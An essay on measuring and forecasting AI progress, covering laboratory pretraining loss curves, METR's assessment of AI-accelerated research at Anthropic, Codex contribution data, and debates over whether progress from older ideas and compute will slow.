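Melanie Mitchell, who studies how people and computers make analogies, told Hanson in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the remaining distance would take 372 years from 2020, the same as the median for the whole survey, and AI would have covered less than 8% of the distance by 2023.

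The field had a suitable test by 1992. Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter had built a program for letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems they tested, including similar letter puzzles.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles using an alphabet in an unfamiliar order. People still did well, but the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it could write and run code, which helped it keep track of the letters' positions.

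On the familiar puzzles, AI matched students centuries earlier than a constant rate implied. It took longer to handle unfamiliar versions, so the date it reached human-level analogy depends on which version counts. Mitchell's 5% figure could still be right for 1992 to 2012, but it was a mistake to assume the same rate for the next twenty years.

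## Do measures inside the laboratories agree with what the public sees?

Public capability scores and the laboratories' own figures both show fast progress in 2026, but they differ for the years just before. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between early 2023 and late 2025, although the best public index score rose more in 2024 than in any other year from 2022 to 2025. Post-training explains most of the difference. The laboratories' figures for how much work AI does are also much larger than their figures for how much faster the models are improving.

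### What a laboratory can measure

Outsiders have to infer research progress from finished models that differ in many ways. A laboratory can run a controlled experiment, training two models with the same compute and data but different methods, to see which has the lower loss. It also knows how much compute its own models took, which outsiders usually have to estimate, and it has results from unreleased models that may be months ahead of anything available to the public.

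Companies keep most of their internal measures secret because publishing them would help competitors. But in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of pretraining loss over several years, and METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He conceded that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham count 13 models. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

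*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. A model with a loss of L gives the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e^(−L), which is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for a later model with a loss of 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the later rate, four years of the earlier decline would take less than seven months.

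The loss fell unevenly between 2022 and 2025. GPT-4 came out about a year after GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. From then until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, the loss barely changed, except in GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The pace since February 2026 is seven times the average for 2022 to 2025, but only about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The flat stretch could be partly an artifact of the change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. GPT-4o's method usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If a file has 1,000 tokens under the old method and the total error is 910, the loss is 0.91. If the new method splits the same file into 980 tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss rises to about 0.93, although the model predicts the file equally well. That increase of about 0.02 is most of a year's decline at the earlier rate. If the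 loss figures weren't corrected for the change, it would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. That text is also all code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that laboratories adjust the share of code in their training data. A model trained on more code should predict code better even if it has not improved as much on other text.

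A loss curve also reflects both research and spending. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI reached that loss with the earlier model by making it larger. OpenAI's graph plots losses against dates, so it shows that pretraining improved but doesn't separate the effects of research and spending. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of each fall came from better methods.

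### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's own curve, which starts with Claude 1 in 2023. Nobody can tell from the two curves which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable. One company could have a lower loss because the code in its data is more repetitive.

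Kaplan also set losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
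| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Among the four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 ranks first by loss but third by capability.

Post-training explains the mismatch. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. A loss test has a model predict the next token immediately, so it doesn't capture the reasoning that o1 and o3 learned, and Pachocki accepts that written-out reasoning does not lower the measured loss. GPT-4.5 had stronger pretraining but was not trained to reason in this way.

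Anthropic's index follows Epoch AI's method, so it raises the same questions about units. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, and its scores should not be compared directly with the public ones. The scores are still close for two of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, a gap of 4.4 points, while Anthropic's gap is 6.5. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Anthropic started from Epoch's data.

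Outsiders can check models with downloadable weights without relying on the companies' own figures. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast scores on the public index rise over time among reasoning models whose base models have equal perplexity. These scores rose 52% as fast as the best score among open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%), so loss would miss about half of recent progress in these models. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading closed models, and OpenAI's losses suggest that a much larger share of their progress came from outside pretraining in 2023 to 2025.

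The two kinds of measure can give dates for a speed-up that are almost two years apart. Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its public index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss did not start falling quickly until February 2026. Both dates can be right because they refer to different parts of the research.

### The case for and against loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike a capability count, loss also reflects small improvements and doesn't require anyone to choose a list of abilities.

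A model's loss is a poor guide to what it will be able to do. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself lists as a difficulty that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Some loss is unavoidable, and without knowing how much, nobody can say what fraction of the possible improvement a fall of 0.1 represents.

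The public argument has mostly been about using loss as a limit. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of loss and other measurements that they won't pass until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit would ignore gains from reinforcement learning and that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. Kaplan also thinks the limit would push development toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

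In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a company could manipulate the number. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to text that does occur, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. They expect auditors to catch something this obvious but worry about subtler versions. They support the proposal overall, as part of a larger set of limits.

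This objection matters more for regulation than for the history of AI. OpenAI trained its older models before anyone proposed a limit on loss, so it had no reason to make them look worse at prediction. If companies adopt a limit, the losses they report afterward will be less reliable for comparing years than those already published. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

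### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made similar statements the same day. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. A reply to that post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

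If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train recent models, they attribute too little of the progress to research. Suppose effective compute rises 100-fold between two models. An outsider who thinks training compute rose 20-fold will attribute a fivefold gain to software. If training compute actually rose fivefold, the gain from software was 20-fold. Measured in logarithms, the outsider would put software's share of the total gain at 35%, when it was actually 65%.

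Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation properly, because the company gave an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each. Kaplan's statement about algorithms is therefore an informed judgment that outsiders can't yet check, and it concerns only one company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, while acknowledging that the company can't see their training data. If Anthropic is more efficient, its figures would understate the role of compute elsewhere.

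### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access than other outsiders. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. The team examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys and internal results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

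Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The published measurement behind this is Anthropic's capability index, which measures results. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so a doubling is more impressive than it would be against the slower progress of 2022 and 2023.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and including other laboratories' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or the result may depend heavily on which models are compared. AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers and may not apply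 to messier work.

METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thought other causes were probably more important in late 2025. If the pace doubled and the extra progress divides proportionally, AI assistance adds 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without it.

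Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's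 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why research effort may have risen much more

A doubling in the pace of capabilities could require a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning, without having taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth. With yearly growth factors of s for software and c for compute, software progress must speed up by a factor m that satisfies

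log c + m × log s = 2 × (log c + log s)

which gives

m = 2 + log c / log s

With compute growing fourfold a year, m is about 2.8 if software grows sixfold and 2.6 if it grows tenfold. Cotra's own estimate is roughly 2.5 to 3.

Cotra also assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labor must then rise by a factor of m², or about 7 to 8 for the values above. Cotra allows a wider range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers make the easier discoveries first.

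This result depends strongly on how much labor matters. With the exponent of 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk used, labor would have to rise by a factor of only 3.3 to 3.6, before allowing for harder discoveries. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the estimate of 10, but staff reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

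### Measures of work inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures of AI development and published a snapshot of its own figures. The first is the share of research and development that AI performs, which measures activity and could rise simply because AI took over routine work. The second is how the company divides its compute among uses, which shows what it puts into research but not what the research produces. The third is how well people oversee AI agents, which concerns safety rather than progress. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to check such figures.

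Anthropic had already published figures on activity. *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. The same article describes an internal survey in which staff estimated that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI.

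Outsiders can examine some of this activity at OpenAI because the code for Codex, its programming agent, is public. Epoch AI analyzed 7,524 accepted changes to the code from April 2025 to June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer working without AI. Epoch used the middle estimate for each change, then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

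| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with over 24 hours of estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% |

No engineer could do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the later figures are good evidence that AI was helping. The fourfold rise from 2.0% to 8.2% is less certain, because the 2.0% represents only two of 101 days. Starting from the next quarter would make the rise about twelvefold. The AI judges also disagreed about absolute times, and for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A constant error would alter every quarter's share but would not by itself produce an upward trend.

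Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved. Suppose an engineer spends one hour using AI to write tests that would have taken 30 hours by hand. If the engineer would never have written those tests without AI, the 29-hour difference is not time saved. The tests may be useful or may add little, but the study does not measure the value of the code.

| Measure | What it measures | Reported change |
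|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per Anthropic engineer | Activity | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their output | Activity, as judged by staff | 4 times |
| Codex days with over 24 hours of estimated work | Activity, converted into hours | From 2.0% to 8.2% of days |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Results of pretraining | Falling 7 times faster |
| Anthropic's capability index | Results of all training | Rising about 2 times faster |

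The figures for Anthropic cover different periods, but one would expect the amount of code to grow more than the capability index. Experiments also need compute, so engineers can write eight times as much code without testing eight times as many ideas, and many of the ideas they test will fail. Someone who judged 2026 by the amount of code would conclude that Anthropic's progress had sped up about four times as much as its capability index shows.

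## Does progress that rests on older research run out?

Progress that rests on older research has not run out so far. Since 2017, several people have argued that AI progress could slow because it came from applying more computing power to old ideas. They were right that a few ideas produced much of the progress and that the largest projects could not keep multiplying their compute tenfold every year. But capabilities then improved faster than before. The slowdown could still come later, and one economic model implies that slower growth in compute would delay some milestones by seven years.

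### The argument and what it assumes

People who expect a slowdown usually rely on three premises:

1. Recent capabilities came mainly from scaling up older ideas.
2. Laboratories cannot keep scaling at the same rate.
3. New ideas are not arriving any faster than before.

Progress will therefore slow unless something makes up for the lost growth in compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If growth in training compute falls to twofold, effective compute will grow only sixfold a year with the same software progress. Software efficiency would have to grow sixfold a year to restore 12-fold growth.

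The age of the ideas matters less than it seems to, because we can't tell from a method's publication date how many of its uses researchers have already found. An old method can have far more unused potential than a new one.

### Somers on a thirty-year-old method

James Somers, a writer and programmer, gave an early version of the argument in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). Nearly every recent success in AI had come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. All of deep learning used backpropagation, a method Hinton and his colleagues had made known in 1986, but computers took another 26 years to become fast enough for it to work well. Somers suggested that AI might therefore be at the end of a revolution, and that progress could level off if researchers had already got nearly all they could from backpropagation.

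The evidence for this was mostly examples of what the systems did badly. One program captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. A network might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to learn to recognize a hot dog, while a small child needs to see only one. Hinton complained that most conference papers were minor variations on existing methods.

Somers advised looking for the next big idea among research that didn't work yet, since backpropagation had been in that position for decades. Hinton was grouping artificial neurons into "capsules" to help a network recognize objects from different viewpoints. At MIT, Eyal Dechter was developing a program that builds up a library of reusable skills. Dechter's adviser expected such problems to take "many, many generations."

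The article came out about three and a half months after the transformer paper, so the next big idea was already in print and had worked immediately. Capsules never became a standard part of leading systems. Somers was right that AI depended on backpropagation, and it still does, because transformers also learn by it. But this dependence turned out to be poor evidence that little progress remained to be made.

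### Fast-growing compute as bad news

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Many people concluded that very capable AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, an essay revised in February 2019. If compute had grown faster than people realized, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and growth that fast could not last.

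On OpenAI's figures, compute doubled about seven times in two years. Someone who believed it had doubled only once would have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of about seven.

Garfinkel considered this the normal way to read such figures because people in other fields do the same. Drug companies have raised research spending exponentially while progress on new drugs has only stayed steady, and they regard that as a serious problem. Garfinkel allowed for one exception. If AI needs a certain amount of compute to match the human brain, and that amount is nearly enough on its own, then faster growth in compute does bring the date forward. But he found it very difficult to make every step of that argument convincing.

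*On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, explains the disagreement with a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

Anyone who learns that compute is higher than they thought has to revise one of the other terms. Garfinkel kept capability fixed and concluded that the algorithms must be worse than previously thought. Someone less sure of how capable AI systems were could conclude instead that capability was higher. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore depends on how well we can measure capability, and in 2018 nobody had a scale like Epoch AI's index or METR's time horizon.

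The essay also drew on work by Ryan Carey, who found that the compute projects used was growing 4 to 12 times faster than the compute a dollar could buy. Companies were sustaining the trend by spending more, and even Google and Amazon could keep that up for only about two and a half more years. The training compute of later systems supports this.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Tenfold-a-year trend from 2017 |
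|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | about 10^23 | 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^25 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^27 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 3 × 10^28 |

The second premise was right about the rate of growth in compute, but AI progress didn't slow when that growth did. GPT-3 took only about three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, yet it could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. Much of the difference in ability came from a better method and from training on general text.

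One forecast in the 2019 essay was accurate. The essay estimated that a human brain performs roughly 10^25 operations in 18 years, and predicted that an AI project would use that many within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed that level in about four years.

### The 2022 version and the replies to it

In May 2022 a first-year PhD student who worked on machine-learning systems updated the argument on the forum LessWrong. The student compared AI's recent progress to the quick gains of a beginner in the gym, saying that researchers had learned one very effective exercise, the transformer, and had been adding weight ever since. Two other advances had made this possible. Pipeline parallelism splits a model among many chips, and self-supervised learning trains a model on questions generated from the data itself, such as guessing hidden words. All three advances dated from 2018 or earlier,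 though self-supervised learning caught on for images only in 2020.

The student thought these gains were nearly used up. The largest training runs cost about $10 million, chips no longer doubled in speed every two years, and nobody was yet willing to spend billions of dollars on a run, so laboratories could not make models a thousand times larger again. The student expected the next few years to bring many advances in neglected applications, less growth in the most studied areas, and no overall acceleration.

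Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI scaling, restated the argument more sharply. In his version, AI had been using up a "compute overhang", computing power that was available before researchers knew how to use it. PaLM, which Google had announced the month before, would be about as large as models got for the foreseeable future. Progress would then have to wait for new research ideas, which arrive unpredictably. Anyone extrapolating from the past few years would be very disappointed. The student called this summary "spot on".

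The best reply was that, since a few ideas had produced so much, AI could evidently go a long way without many new ones, and one more might support several more years of progress. Suppose ten years of progress rested on two ideas, or one for every five years. If ideas arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − e^(−3/5), or 45%. On these assumptions, progress is uneven and hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect it to be slow.

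Other commenters questioned the second and third premises. One thought training budgets could keep growing if more useful models brought in more money, because human labor is expensive. Another suggested that innovation only looked slow because transformers worked so well that researchers had stopped pursuing alternatives.

### Checking the premises against events

The remark about billions of dollars was reasonable in 2022 but soon became outdated. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development, mostly on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' source for OpenAI's spending plans through 2030 is a September 2025 news report about the company's "$350 billion computing cost problem". The cost of individual training runs is harder to establish because laboratories rarely publish it.

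The evidence on the size of training runs is more favorable to the student. Kaplan's upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models of 2026 is only 40 times what PaLM used four years earlier, whereas fourfold growth each year would have meant a 256-fold increase. The largest Claude models may have used more, but the limit for most of the models supports the view that scaling could not continue at the old rate.

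The student's forecast of no acceleration was wrong. ChatGPT came out six months after the post, and Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both began growing faster in 2024. Lewis's objection that capability has no scale with equal units applies to claims that AI is hitting a wall as much as to claims of acceleration, so the choice of measure matters. The predicted slowdown did happen in pretraining, where OpenAI's loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years.

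Later research also supports much of the first premise, because most of the software progress in text prediction up to 2023 came from the transformer and a correction to how labs scaled it.

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. OpenAI released its first one 28 months after the post. The student's argument fails whether training a model to reason counts as a new idea or an old one. If it is new, one more idea led to a lot of progress, as the reply had predicted. If it is old, because researchers were training networks from rewards in 1992, then older research could still produce more progress than the student thought.

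A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, gives more evidence that one idea can produce a lot of progress. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If these speedups had come from two separate advances that built on each other, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once. The commenter, nostalgebraist, therefore suspects that the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning, reached Anthropic later. The data are sparse, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance instead.

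Progress from a new idea can also run out. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a laboratory's training compute and reaches 50% two years later, while the total grows fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, therefore predicted that growth in time horizons, then tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR still estimated growth of about tenfold a year.

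### Unsolved basic problems

A current version of the argument concerns problems that language models leave unsolved. One proponent lists six: planning a task as nested subtasks, continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends), learning from video, learning from few examples, generalizing to unfamiliar situations, and reliability. This proponent holds that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that AI with the general abilities of a person is very unlikely within five to ten years.

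Evidence from 2026 contradicts this for planning. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours, and a model can hardly finish a 27-hour task without dividing it into parts and keeping track of them.

Reliability has improved a great deal but is still low for long tasks. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model completes 99% of tasks that are 1/99 as long as its 50% horizon. That is about 16 minutes for a model with a 27-hour horizon, up from about two seconds for GPT-4, which had a 3.5-minute horizon. These figures are only illustrative, because METR would need many more tests to measure 99% reliability directly.

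Whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from few examples depends on whether its training data counts. It could learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. But it acquired that ability by training on about 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

The argument is strongest for continual learning. METR's time horizons provide no evidence of progress on it, because a model starts each task afresh. Laboratories can partly compensate by training new models every few months or letting a model keep written notes, but an employee who remembered a job only through notes would still be at a disadvantage.

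The evidence on generalization is mixed. AI was proving new theorems by 2026, which it could not do by repeating its training data. But models did poorly on METR's tests of judgment, and Newsroom America cites the choice of a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to teach by reinforcement learning.

The list is useful for deciding what to test but is weak support for a forecast. Time horizons rose from minutes to more than a day without anyone announcing a solution to planning, so a basic problem can shrink gradually. The person who drew up the list also argues that nobody can predict progress in basic science, which makes it hard to defend a forecast of any particular number of years.

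### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues put the link between compute and progress into equations. Let Y be the time horizon, A software efficiency, C training compute and E the compute that a laboratory uses for experiments. The model assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), and that research improves software at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

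More experiments make software improve faster, and a higher β means that improvements become harder to find as software gets better. If experimental compute keeps growing exponentially, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If laboratories also keep the same split between training and experiments, then

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon with the same software. The researchers estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Those values give the following results:

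| Compute growth per year | Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.7 times | 15 times | 6.8 months |
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 3.9 times | 13.6 months |
| None | None | None | Never |

In this model, compute drives all progress, including what looks like research. The researchers tested one prediction, that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's size matched its training data. The line flattened somewhat at the top. They used the same equations to estimate software progress at about 3.5-fold a year, though this estimate is very uncertain.

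The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which implies growth near the past rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterward. On that projection, the horizon at 50% success reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the old trend implied. At 80% success, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

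The model's main weakness is its assumption that only compute limits research. Adding human labor to the model changes little, because OpenAI's staff has grown by only about 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But AI can add research labor much faster than hiring can, and the researchers say their model does not allow for software progress that speeds up without more compute.

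Events in 2026 suggest that this omission matters. The model was fitted to a period when horizons doubled every seven months. Under its equation, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year, instead of fourfold, for horizons to double every 3.6 months. But METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic. The predicted slowdown after 2028 could still happen, because less compute would probably mean less progress even if the relationship is looser than the model assumes.

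### If AI supplies the ideas

IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic thinks progress may accelerate as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs. If it does, the third premise, that new ideas are not arriving faster, would be false for as long as AI kept getting better at research.

Davidson explains how researchers try to work out whether such progress would sustain itself with compute held constant. They estimate

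r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, doubling research inputs more than doubles software efficiency, and progress accelerates because the better AI supplies still more research. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before. Davidson's hypothetical company improved its software 3.3-fold by the usual calculation, but only 2.5-fold when tested at the old level of compute. If its research inputs had tripled, r would be 1.09 (log 3.3 / log 3) by the usual calculation and 0.83 at the old level of compute. Methods that need larger training runs could therefore determine whether r is above 1, though Davidson guesses that they have little effect on companies' real figures.

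Lorica reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubled pace rules out strong claims that a shortage of compute would make extra research labor useless, but still considers it plausible that compute will become the limit later.

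Cotra points out that if AI doubles the speed of research, the easier discoveries run out sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI's contribution then has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, or progress will slow.

### When to extrapolate and when to model the inputs

For forecasts of a year or two, extending the visible trend has worked better than predicting a slowdown from inputs. Extending the one-hour horizon of early 2025 with a seven-month doubling time would have given a forecast of seven or eight hours for November 2026. METR found up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, so a forecast of slower growth would have been even further off.

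Reasoning from inputs also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labor and labor is one of several inputs. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic that October was about 2 times. Each step in such a calculation can be reasonable, but underestimating one share makes the result too low.

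Extrapolating from a short trend is unreliable. After Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if time horizons doubled every month from 87 hours. By the end of the year they would reach 87 × 2^7, or 11,136 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The essay called this unlikely. METR's highest figure in November was about 1/400 of that, though it covered only public models and used different tasks.

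A model of the inputs is more useful when an input is about to change. In 2018 every point on OpenAI's graph of compute suggested further rapid growth, but Carey asked who would pay for it and correctly predicted that it would end. Similarly, a forecast for the 2030s should account for an expected shortage of money or chips, even if the capability trend is still unbroken at the time.

The two approaches may not conflict over the next few years. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they will reach one working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, too early for the slowdown in OpenAI's projection to delay it. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the fall of 2028, when slower growth in compute might have begun to affect them.
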